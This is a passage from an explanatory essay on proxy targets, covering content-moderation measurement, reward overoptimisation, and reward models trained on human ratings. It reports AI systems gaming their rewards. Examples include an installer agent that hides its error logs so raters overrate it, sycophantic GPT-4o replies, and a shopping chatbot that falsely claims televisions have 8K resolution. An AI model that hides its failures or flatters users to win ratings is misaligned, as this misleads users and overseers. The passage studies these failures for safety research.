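A poor risk score makes this estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. When Dobi and colleagues severely degraded the score in a simulation, the confidence interval widened by 63%, but the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true value. In Pinterest's real data, the share of violations among checked posts was 6 to 11 times as high when selection used the score as when it depended on views alone. Relying on the score too heavily also makes the estimate less precise. In another simulation, raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the interval by 46%, but raising it to 4 made the interval 2.9 times as wide as it was at 1.

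Weighting can't correct mistakes by the people or models that check the posts, and even a low rate of false alarms matters when violations are rare. If the checker in the example above wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless views, it would produce about one false alarm among the 990 low-score views, where the reviewers found only one violation. Pinterest therefore has people recheck a random part of the sample.

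A change in how content is checked can also look like a change in the content itself. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) shows the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rising from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed this apparent increase to changes in how it trains reviewers and organises their work. It also said it was starting to use AI to help measure prevalence, and that its next reports would reflect this.

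In the next results, from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), the prevalence of the same kind of content on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta credits language models that help it enforce the rule. That may be right, but if similar models both remove posts and measure what remains, the measurement may miss the same violations that enforcement missed. Pinterest tries to avoid this by labeling its sample with a separate model from those that enforce its rules.

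Prevalence sampling largely solves the problem of unreviewed posts, but it measures harm only as well as the rules define it. Meta's metric is based on the assumption that the impact of violating content is proportional to its views, but a post that encourages self-harm may do more damage to one vulnerable reader than to a thousand others. The metric also leaves out private conversations on Messenger and Instagram, where grooming can take place.

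### The case for predicting rule violations

Other people can check a decision against a written rule. In the study by Singh and colleagues, two people who used Bluesky's label definitions agreed in 91% of cases on whether a post was safe. A user whose post breaks no rule can say so in an appeal, but would find it much harder to contest a prediction that the post will harm some unidentified reader.

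Rules also let a company or regulator measure a system's errors. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy" of automated moderation, but Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, point out that the law doesn't define accuracy. If 0.3% of posts broke the rules, a system that never removed anything would be 99.7% accurate. Wei and colleagues recommend that platforms report precision and recall. A platform can estimate its recall by dividing the number of violations it acted on by the total number of violations, estimated from a random sample of posts. To estimate the total number of harmful posts from a sample, someone would first have to decide what counts as harm.

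The large platforms generally enforce written rules. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a gradual move to AI-led enforcement, in which people still write the rules and users can report posts and appeal decisions. In mid-2026, Meta estimated its precision, the share of removals that were correct, at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. When Meta published its first such figures in 2025, Social Media Today objected that a company that removes far less content will make fewer mistakes. Precision can also rise when a company acts only on the clearest cases, so it means little without recall, the share of rule-breaking posts that the company removes.

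Written rules also help AI models. When Majumdar and colleagues gave models only short definitions of Bluesky's labels, the models flagged far more posts than people did. Adding detailed rules roughly halved the number flagged. With the full policy, Google's Gemini 3.5 found 67% of the unsafe posts in the random sample, and 55% of the posts it flagged were unsafe. A company can also revise these rules without collecting new labels.

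### Comparing the two tasks

Mazzoni and Failla tested models on finding rule violations and on finding harmful content. They used two "System One" models, which read instructions in ordinary language but return a choice or a probability instead of text. Jev was the better of the two.

For rule violations, Jev had to name the broken rule or answer that none was broken. On a test set of Reddit comments, half of which broke a rule, it was right 53.6% of the time when given the full list of rules and up to five similar past decisions. Always answering "no rules broken" would have scored 50%. On sentences written to test Facebook's hate-speech policy, Jev recognised 96.5% of violations but named the right part of the policy for only 54.3%.

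For harmful content, Jev only had to answer yes or no. It was right for about 87% of Bluesky posts when it was given similar past decisions, and for about 74% of the tweets in OLID.

These results don't show that harm is easier to predict than rule violations, because the datasets differ and naming the right rule is harder than answering yes or no. In addition, the Bluesky posts came from Majumdar and colleagues' dataset, in which annotators called a post unsafe only if it met one of Bluesky's definitions. Jev was therefore predicting rule violations in that test too, but without seeing the rules.

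The comparison reveals a weakness in the argument about appeals. A model can be good at recognising violations but poor at identifying which rule a post breaks, and a user needs to know the rule to contest the decision. Past decisions raised Jev's accuracy at choosing the rule by 5 to 22 percentage points even when it already had every rule, so the written rules evidently didn't fully describe how people apply them. A model that learns from past decisions may also copy moderators' inconsistencies.

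### What the rules leave out

The main objection to predicting rule violations is that posts can do harm without breaking a rule. Dobi and colleagues found that the posts Pinterest's language model wrongly flags are usually borderline material that makes the site worse for users but doesn't quite break the policy. Pinterest counts these cases as errors and adjusts the model's instructions to exclude them. This makes the model's flags a more accurate measure of rule violations but may make them a poorer measure of users' experience.

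Many people can also encounter violations even when prevalence is low. A Meta data scientist told a New Mexico jury in March 2026 that content banned by Meta's rules makes up 0.35% of what teenagers see on Instagram (Dinzeo, 2026). At that rate, a teenager who sees 300 posts a day would see about one banned post a day on average. The figure is therefore compatible with surveys in which most teenagers say they have seen violent content, even before counting harmful posts that the rules allow.

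Rules may also drift towards what software can detect. Bluesky's software sends images to a commercial classifier and adds a label when certain scores pass fixed thresholds, such as 0.96 for self-harm. Singh and colleagues examined 36 unsafe posts that this system had missed. In 22 cases, a relevant score was at least 0.55 but below the threshold. In the other 14, the classifier had detected something relevant with high confidence, but Bluesky's software had no rule for acting on it.

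Singh and colleagues found the opposite mistake in a group of posts labelled as self-harm, which shared an 1863 photograph of an enslaved man's scarred back. People had posted it to protest against the erasure of the history of slavery. The scars probably triggered the label, because they are much easier for software to detect than the reason for posting the photograph.

Careful rule-writing can't remove all disagreement either. When two AI models with the same Bluesky policy reached different decisions, Majumdar and colleagues asked two people which decision was better. Agreement between the two people was only 0.27, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Often, one model labeled a post rude while the other applied an exception and labeled it safe.

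Predicting harm directly would not solve these problems, because someone would still have to decide which posts to label as harmful. For decisions about individual posts, violations of a written rule seem the better target, since users can challenge the rule and the company can change it when it proves too narrow. But the company needs evidence that doesn't depend on its rules to notice that they are too narrow.

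Applying a different definition to a random sample can provide some of that evidence. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* describes a study of six platforms in which professional fact-checkers, instead of the platforms' own reviewers, judged whether posts were false or misleading. The researchers gave posts with more views a greater chance of selection, so their results reflect what people see.

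Surveys can measure harm more directly. In *What if Social Media Companies Competed on Safety, Like Car Companies?* (Haidt, Hancock and Lim, 2026), Haidt and Hancock disagree about how much social media harms teenagers, but both want independent measurements of the harms on each platform. Surveys can also miss harm, because people who seek out self-harm content may not describe it as harmful. Still, if the prevalence of rule violations on a platform falls while its users report as many bad experiences as before, the company should check whether its rules cover what those users describe.

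## How optimisation widens the gap between target and outcome

A model that predicts which posts break a platform's rules leaves the posts as they are. If the platform instead trains its recommendation system to show as few violations as possible, the system could succeed by choosing upsetting posts that stop just short of breaking the rules. The count of violations would then become a poorer guide to readers' experience.

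*Optimisation pressure* is how strongly a system is selected or trained to raise its score on the target. Training a model to predict a target rewards it for matching recorded values, but training a system to maximise the target rewards any behaviour that raises it, including behaviour that was rare or absent in the data that made the target look suitable.

### Paying for one task of two

Economists have studied this problem in the design of wages. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in order to teach the skills on the test. In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina was caught giving students the answers to a state test to improve her performance rating.

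In a simple version of their model, a worker puts effort *t*<sub>1</sub> into a measured task and *t*<sub>2</sub> into an unmeasured one, at a personal cost *C*(*t*<sub>1</sub>, *t*<sub>2</sub>). The employer gains *B*(*t*<sub>1</sub>, *t*<sub>2</sub>) but sees only *x*, which is *t*<sub>1</sub> plus random noise, and pays a wage of α*x* + β. If the worker doesn't mind risk and does some of both tasks, the best rate of pay for measured performance is

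α = *B*<sub>1</sub> − *B*<sub>2</sub> × (*C*<sub>12</sub> / *C*<sub>22</sub>).

*B*<sub>1</sub> and *B*<sub>2</sub> are the employer's gains from one more unit of each kind of effort. The ratio *C*<sub>12</sub>/*C*<sub>22</sub>, built from second derivatives of the cost, is the amount of unmeasured effort the worker withdraws for each extra unit of measured effort. If both kinds of effort are worth 10, the best pay rate for measured effort is 6 when the worker withdraws 0.4 units and zero when the worker withdraws a full unit. When the tasks help each other, the ratio is negative and the employer should pay more than 10.

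Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a builder whose unmeasured work, such as attention to detail, is essential to the job. Any bonus for finishing on time would draw all the builder's effort to speed, so the homeowner should pay a fixed price. They assume that the builder will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus and divide it as the homeowner asks.

### Ten units of effort

Suppose an agent has 10 units of effort, and the value of its work is the square root of its measured effort plus the square root of its unmeasured effort. It starts with 3 units on each kind of effort and leaves 4 unused. Its designer then rewards only measured effort.

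| Measured effort (the target) | Unmeasured effort | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3.46 |
| 7 | 3 | 4.38 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

At first the agent uses its spare effort, and the target and the value rise together. Once the spare effort runs out, each further unit of measured effort has to come from the unmeasured task. The value falls from then on and ends below where it started. Splitting effort equally, 5 and 5, gives the highest value, 4.47, but an agent rewarded only for measured effort has no reason to choose that split.

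The same target would be excellent for prediction among agents that all put 3 units into the unmeasured task, since ranking them by measured effort is the same as ranking them by value. A designer who tested the target on these agents would find no fault in it, because none of them had yet taken effort from the unmeasured task.

The size of the loss depends on the starting value. If the agent had started with 2 units on each task, for a value of 2.83, moving everything to the measured task would still have increased the value. But if value were the sum of the two logarithms instead of the two square roots, it would fall without limit as unmeasured effort approached zero.

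### Rewards that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this result. In the model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world, and their utility *U* rises with each one. Resources are limited, so only states *s* with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 are possible, where *C* also rises with each attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value. A machine maximises a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and does not depend on the rest.

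The theorem has two conditions:

- For every utility level *u*, the set of possible states with utility of at least *u* is closed and bounded. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. How low depends on *u* and the proxy.

If both conditions hold, fully maximising the proxy leaves the person with a utility of *u* or less, however low *u* is. Even in the state with the highest proxy score among those with utility of at least *u*, the machine can raise the score by lowering the omitted attribute a little and using the freed resources to increase a rewarded one. The highest possible score must therefore occur in a state with utility below *u*. The first condition holds, for example, when utility and cost are sums over the attributes, the cost per unit of increasing each attribute never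 falls below some positive minimum, and the utility gained per unit of cost shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure, but well-being is very hard to measure. In their simulation, rewarding any two of the four raised total utility at first but eventually reduced it.

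The theorem applies to a machine that pursues one fixed proxy to the end. It doesn't establish how soon the harm begins, and a real system may stop while the proxy is still helping. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the harm disappears if the machine can hold every omitted attribute constant, which in the effort example would stop it at 7 and 3. This is hard to do when nobody has a full list of those attributes. Alternatively, the designer can keep revising the proxy to cover whatever currently matters most, which works if the machine changes the world slowly enough between revisions and doesn't waste resources.

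Economists have long accepted that no contract covers every circumstance, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that AI researchers should see incomplete rewards the same way, not just as poor engineering. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to AI training and prove that a system with limited resources puts too little effort into any aspect of quality that its evaluators don't check.

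They expect this to get worse as systems use more tools, because evaluators should check how the system combines tools as well as how it uses each one. If half of all pairs of tools interact, a system with 4 tools has at least 7 aspects of quality to check, and one with 20 tools has at least 115. Evaluators who check one aspect per tool would cover at most 57% of them with 4 tools and 17% with 20. These figures assume that every interaction needs its own check, but a single test of the finished work might cover many.

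"Too little" here means less than the ideal, which isn't necessarily harmful. An agent at 7 and 3 falls short of the ideal value of 4.47 but has improved on its starting value. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) criticise much of the theory for comparing systems only with the best possible result. They propose comparing a system with what would happen if nobody deployed it, and count only results worse than that as harmful.

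### The rise and fall of the true score

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the best-known measurements of this pattern. The experiments used GPT-3 language models, which are far weaker than current ones. Companies often train language models against a *reward model*, which is trained on human judgments to score replies. Collecting enough human judgments to measure how results change with more optimisation would have been expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its rankings of pairs of replies, then optimised a language model against a small reward model and checked the results with the gold one.

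They measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point by the *KL divergence*,

KL = Σ *P*(*y*) log[*P*(*y*) / *Q*(*y*)],

where *P*(*y*) is the new model's probability of giving reply *y*, and *Q*(*y*) is the starting model's. It is zero if the two models behave identically, and large if the new one often gives replies that the old one almost never gave. One way to optimise is to generate *n* replies and keep the one with the highest score, known as best-of-*n*. Its KL is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 5.9 for 1,000 replies.

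Writing *d* for the square root of the KL, Gao and colleagues found that the gain in the gold score was close to

- *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n*, and
- *d*(α − β log *d*) for reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself to earn higher rewards.

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data separately for each method. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. Under the first formula, the gold score returns to its starting level at four times the KL of the peak, and under the second at about seven times. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using up to 1,000 replies, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data gave better gold scores.

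Random error alone would not cause the fall in true quality. Suppose the score a system maximises is true quality plus unrelated noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. On average, true quality then rises by half as much as the score, so more optimisation still helps. For true quality to fall, the errors must behave differently, for example by growing as the model moves away from the replies used to train the reward model.

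*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model on people's preferences without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score and found that the earlier formula for reinforcement learning fitted these methods too.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a model can usefully move for a given amount of data. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the average gain in true score is at most

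σ √(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}),

where *K* is the permitted KL, *M* is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true scores among replies and *p* is the share of replies relevant to a given prompt. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, moving further can't raise this limit. Doubling the data adds only about 0.7 to the useful KL.

They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest reward model, the peak gold score closely followed the square root of log *M* (*R*² = 0.992). The plain logarithm fitted almost as well (0.990), so the test doesn't establish the exact formula. Growth proportional to *M* or its square root fitted much worse. More data therefore allows more optimisation, but the amount it allows grows slowly.

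### Staying close to a trusted starting point

If a target stops working when a system's behaviour changes too much, one remedy is to limit that change. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that designers choose a target because it correlates with the true reward under some familiar behaviour, called the base policy. In a traffic simulation, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys as long as cars drive roughly as people do. When the researchers trained a few self-driving cars to maximise average speed, those cars blocked the ramps onto the highway. Traffic on the highway sped up, while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

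Let *r* be the correlation between the target and the true reward under the base policy. Let *G*<sub>T</sub> and *G* be the new system's gains in the target and in the true reward, each in standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

*G* ≥ (1/*r*) [*G*<sub>T</sub> − √((1 − *r*²) χ²)].

χ² measures how much the new system's mix of situations and actions differs from the base policy's. Like KL, it is zero when the two mixes are the same, but it rises much faster than KL when situations or actions that were rare under the base policy become common under the new system.

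Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the target rises by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward must have risen by at least half a standard deviation. If χ² is 4, the true reward may have fallen, but by no more than a quarter of a standard deviation. The weaker the correlation, the less the system can move before a rise in the true reward is no longer guaranteed.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested several kinds of limit. The table shows the true reward (higher is better) in four of their five settings. In the language model setting, a larger reward model supplied the "true" reward.

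| Training | Traffic | Pandemic policy | Insulin dosing | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Target, no limit | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Target, KL limit on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Target, χ² limit on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – |

Every system ended up far worse than the base policy without a limit, but better than it with the χ² limit, even though the flawed target was the same. With the limit, the systems achieved most of the possible improvement in the traffic and insulin settings, but little of it in the pandemic setting.

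These results are for each limit at the strength that gave the highest true reward, and a designer who can't observe that reward couldn't identify that strength. The theorem suggests a strength based on *r*, which a designer could estimate from a sample of true outcomes under the base policy. Using that strength still doesn't guarantee any improvement, because the safest choice may be to keep the base policy. Gao and colleagues had found less benefit from a KL penalty. In their experiments it worked like stopping training early and gave no better gold score for a given KL, though they warned that this could depend on the training settings.

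### When staying close is not enough

The insulin results show one way a limit can fail. The target put weight on the cost of insulin, so the system learned to give slightly less. Each dose was close to the base policy's, but the small differences added up and took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. A limit on individual actions did not catch this, but one that also covered the resulting glucose levels did. The two limits are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single reply, but they can differ for a system that takes many steps.

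A limit on KL can also fail when the target is occasionally wrong by an enormous amount. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study errors with a "heavy tail", meaning that extreme values are much less rare than under a normal distribution. Suppose that, through error, one reply in a million scores at least 1,000. A system that gives such replies 1% of the time raises its average score by about 10, at a KL of 0.08. If one reply in a trillion scores at least a million, a system can get the same rise by giving such a reply once in 100,000 times, at a KL of 0.00015. Almost all its replies are unchanged, so their true quality is no better. With normally distributed scores, a KL of 0.08 allows a rise of at most 0.4 standard deviations.

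Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty works if the errors have light tails and are unrelated to true quality, and that loosening the penalty can then raise true quality without bound. The two reward models they examined appeared to have light tails. For one of them, they searched for text strings with unusually high scores. Producing the best of these 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average score by less than 0.03. However, they doubt that real errors are unrelated to quality, and future sources of reward may have heavier tails. Capping the reward would prevent the failure that heavy tails cause.

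The starting point may be less trustworthy than it looks. A language model's starting version usually imitates human text, and Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a system can stay close to an imitation while moving far from the people it imitates. In an unfamiliar situation, even a good imitator is uncertain about what those people would do, so it might give a 0.1% chance to an action they would never take. A system that always takes that action in that situation adds only about 6.9 to its KL from the imitator, but its KL from the people is infinite.

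More training data helps little, because new kinds of situation keep arising. In the paper's idealised model, the safe KL limit grows with the amount of data more slowly than almost any function one could write down. That model assumes a perfect statistical imitator and a system capable enough to exploit the imitator's uncertainty. Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model while keeping it close to another model, Mixtral, and it did exploit the probability Mixtral still gave to simple behaviour, with results that were bad but not catastrophic. They propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, though they had no practical way to test one.

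### Comparing the errors under pressure

The earlier comparison of selection bias with the target gap averaged each error over the cases a model would meet. When a system is trained to maximise the target, the designer needs to know how large the errors are in the cases the system could bring about.

Optimisation can widen both the gap between target and outcome and the effect of errors in predicting the target. In the experiments with gold reward models, the smaller models learned from the gold model's choices, so the target matched the outcome. The true score fell because the smaller models had learned imperfectly from limited data. A score learned from selective records has a similar weakness. If a lender's model overrates a type of applicant who has never received a loan, a system that searches for the highest scores will tend to find those applicants. Keeping the broad outcome as the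 target is therefore not automatically safer.

In the effort example, by contrast, the agent's designer measures the target perfectly, so more data on it would not help. The harm comes entirely from what the target omits, and depends on whether the system can take resources from the omitted part and how far that part can fall. Predicting STEMI takes nothing away from patients with unstable angina. But if a hospital were paid only for the STEMIs it treated, it could move staff and beds away from those patients, even if its diagnoses stayed as accurate as before.

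Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that the danger grows with a system's ability. They prove that, under certain conditions, a capable enough system that pursues a fixed target based on outcomes does worse than one acting at random, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. The proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome, or one group of similar outcomes, reveals nothing about the value of the others. People's preferences are more regular than that, so a designer would probably need less information than the theorem implies. They also prove that some target, combined with the right amount of optimisation pressure, can beat the starting level, but they don't show how to find that amount.

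In practice, finding the point where further optimisation starts to lower the true value requires measuring true outcomes again as the system changes. A correlation between target and outcome measured under the starting behaviour is weak evidence of how the two relate when behaviour is very different. In the effort example, a designer who checked the true value at a measured effort of 7, and again at 9, would see it fall from 4.38 to 4.00 while the target was still rising, and would know to go back.

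## Reward models trained on human ratings

The reward models in the overoptimisation experiments failed because they predicted their judge's scores imperfectly. When the judges are people, even perfectly predicted scores may be the wrong target, because people can be mistaken about what they are judging.

### From comparisons to a reward

To build a reward model, a company shows people pairs of replies, or pairs of records of what an AI agent did, and asks which is better. Programmers usually assume that a person who values the two at *G*(A) and *G*(B) chooses A with probability

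*P*(A over B) = σ(β[*G*(A) − *G*(B)]),

where σ again converts any number into a probability, and β measures how consistently the person picks the option they value more. If β is 1, people choose a reply that is one point better 73% of the time, and a reply that is two points better 88% of the time. Programmers run this calculation in reverse, adjusting the reward model until its scores account for the choices people made. The company then uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to produce replies with high scores.

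The record of human comparisons has no missing labels, since every compared pair has a choice, but people can only judge what they see. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People rating videos of its attempts sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because from the camera's angle the hand seemed to be holding it.

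### What training maximises when raters see only part of the work

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this problem mathematically. An agent's work passes through a sequence of states *s*, with a true total value, or *return*, of *G*(*s*). The rater sees only some observations *o*, such as a log file, and forms a belief *B*(*s*′ | *o*), the probability that the true sequence was *s*′. If *o*(*s*) is what the rater sees when *s* happens, the return the rater believes in is

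*G*<sub>obs</sub>(*s*) = Σ *B*(*s*′ | *o*(*s*)) *G*(*s*′),

where the sum covers every sequence *s*′. This is the average value of everything the rater thinks may have happened.

A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. Let *J* be the average of *G* over what a policy does, and *J*<sub>obs</sub> the average of *G*<sub>obs</sub>. Lang and colleagues prove that if the same events always produce the same observations, then with unlimited comparisons the policy that scores highest under the learned reward is the one with the highest *J*<sub>obs</sub>. Collecting more ratings therefore doesn't help. The raters in this model have the right values and weigh them sensibly, so the error comes entirely from what they can't see.

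The paper defines two ways in which the resulting policy can go wrong, compared with the policy that is truly best:

- *Deceptive inflation*: raters overestimate its work by more on average, and *J*<sub>obs</sub> is higher.
- *Overjustification*: raters underestimate its work by less on average, but *J* is lower.

If the policy that looks best to raters is not truly best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best to them, then the policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. "Deceptive" describes a policy's effect on raters and doesn't require intent.

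### An agent that can hide its errors

The paper's main example is an agent that installs software on a user's computer. Installing a graphics driver is worth 1 point. The agent can then try to install CUDA, a package that needs the driver, which adds 10 points if it works and subtracts 5 if it fails. The agent can log any errors as usual or use a command that hides them. Here a hidden failure subtracts one point more than a logged one.

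The rater sees only the log. If the log mentions the driver but not CUDA, the agent may have stopped after installing the driver, which has a return of 1, or it may have failed to install CUDA and hidden the error, which has a return of −5. A rater who thinks these are equally likely rates the log −2. The same rater gives a logged failure its true return of −4, so hiding a failure raises the rating by 2 even though it lowers the return by 1.

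The table gives each policy's average return in two cases. In case 1, CUDA installs successfully 50% of the time, and a rater who sees only the driver in the log thinks the chance of a hidden failure is 50%. In case 2, CUDA installs successfully 10% of the time, and the rater thinks the chance of a hidden failure is 90%.

| After installing the driver | Case 1: true return | Case 1: rater's estimate | Case 2: true return | Case 2: rater's estimate |
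|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |

In case 1, training selects the policy that hides errors, which is deceptive inflation. In case 2, the agent should stop, but the rater would probably assume the short log hides a failure. Training therefore selects an attempt that will usually fail, because its log shows clearly what happened. This is overjustification, and it loses 3.5 points.

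Making raters more suspicious works only in some cases. With these values, training stops favouring hidden errors once the rater's suspicion is above five sixths, which is enough to produce the best policy in case 1. But when CUDA succeeds less than a third of the time, the agent should stop, and no level of suspicion makes training select that. If an attempt with hidden errors fails, its log is the same as if the agent had stopped, and if it succeeds, its log looks much better. Stopping therefore looks worse to the rater unless success is impossible.

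Too much trust can also cause deceptive inflation. In another example, the agent's task is to install Python and then NumPy, a mathematics library that shows no message when it installs successfully. If raters are 90% sure that silence means success, training selects an agent that never tries to install NumPy. If they are only 10% sure, training selects one that produces long logs that the raters would rather not see.

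### Assumptions that would remove the problem

The gap disappears if raters see everything that affects the return. Their choices then reveal the true value of every sequence, apart from a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. Full checks are expensive, but Lang and colleagues suggest that a company could combine a few of them with many cheaper ratings.

The gap also disappears if the rater knows exactly which policy the agent follows and reasons perfectly about its likely results. A rater who knew that the agent always hid its errors would treat a log without CUDA as a failure. But the policy changes throughout training, so the rater would have to keep up with every change. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic.

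Third, the developer may know the raters' beliefs and correct for them. This works if only one set of values, apart from a constant, could have led people with those beliefs to make those choices. The CUDA example doesn't meet this condition, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent used the command that hides errors. From the ratings, the developer can learn only the average value of the two kinds of success, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. A reward that greatly overvalues success with the hiding command would fit the ratings just as well if it undervalued ordinary success enough to keep that average the same.

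Lang and colleagues tried this correction in four simulated cases where ordinary training had chosen the wrong policy. The correction led to the best policy in three of them, though the researchers attributed one success (case 2 above) to luck. In case 1, the agent still hid its errors.

Lang and Forré describe a rater's belief as a list of features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball, because real raters don't assign probabilities to every possible history of a computer. They assume that people value an outcome by adding up the values of its features. If the developer knows that a rater thought the hand was holding the ball, the developer can count the rater's approval in favour of grasping the ball rather than hovering in front of it. Nobody has a complete list of the features people care about, but Lang and Forré prove that a broader model can replace the exact one if it can represent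 the rater's features and beliefs and the ratings leave no ambiguity. They suggest building such a model from a large AI system's internal representations, but their work is theoretical and they haven't tested this.

Raters can also be wrong about what the agent can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) gives an example in which a rater prefers the start of a route that would be best for an agent that makes no mistakes. An agent trained on that preference may do worse because it can't follow the rest of the route perfectly. In an experiment, changing people's beliefs about the agent's abilities changed their preferences. Companies may therefore get more useful ratings by telling raters what a system can and can't do.

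### When only some users leave ratings

Companies can also collect ratings from their users. ChatGPT has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but users don't have to press them, so these ratings are selective labels as well as opinions. Suppose a blunt reply satisfies 70% of users and a flattering one satisfies 50%. Suppose also that 2% of users satisfied by the blunt reply press thumbs-up, compared with 10% of those satisfied by the flattering one, and that 5% of dissatisfied users press thumbs-down for either reply. Then 48% of the blunt reply's ratings are positive, compared with 67% of the flattering reply's.

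In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made ChatGPT noticeably more *sycophantic*, or inclined to tell users what they want to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout.

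The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Each change had looked beneficial on its own. Before the release, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update based on those results and later called this "the wrong call".

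OpenAI doesn't say whether users who left ratings differed from those who didn't. Any such difference was probably not the whole problem, because the trial also looked at how people used the model, which doesn't depend on anyone leaving a rating. OpenAI's explanation is that user feedback can favour agreeable replies. If so, ratings from every user would have given a more precise average but would still have favoured those replies.

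People disagree about whether to use such ratings at all. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI replies, in effect, that the signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Both may be right, because a signal that reliably identifies bad replies isn't necessarily safe to maximise. OpenAI kept the option of using the ratings, but added tests for sycophancy and said it would block a release over concerns about behaviour even when user trials look good.

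### Ratings given after the consequences

In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement on the withdrawn update, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Someone who asks for advice usually rates it before finding out whether it was good. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out that such a rating depends on the user's prediction of what will happen, which the advice itself influences. A chatbot can therefore earn higher ratings by making users too optimistic.

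They propose simulating the consequences and showing them to raters before asking for a rating. In the main experiments, a chatbot helped customers choose between three products whose features only the chatbot could see. A larger language model played the customer, simulated the result of the purchase and rated the chatbot. Training on ratings given before the result made the simulated customers more satisfied but left them worse off. One chatbot falsely told a customer that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer needed.

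The researchers then had 200 people each shop with one of two trained chatbots. The utility score is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. For a suitable one, it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
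| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that compared the two chatbots on immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, those ratings did not correlate significantly with how well customers did.

A product's features are much easier to reveal than the consequences of career or medical advice, which may take years and depend on many other events. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complex, multi-stage situations would need more elaborate simulations. They also argue that the simulator need not be perfect. Its errors don't depend on what the chatbot tells the user, they reason, so the chatbot gains nothing by distorting its answers. The ratings can still be wrong, however. If the simulator shows an unreliable product as reliable, training will reward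 the chatbot for recommending it.

### Approving steps instead of results

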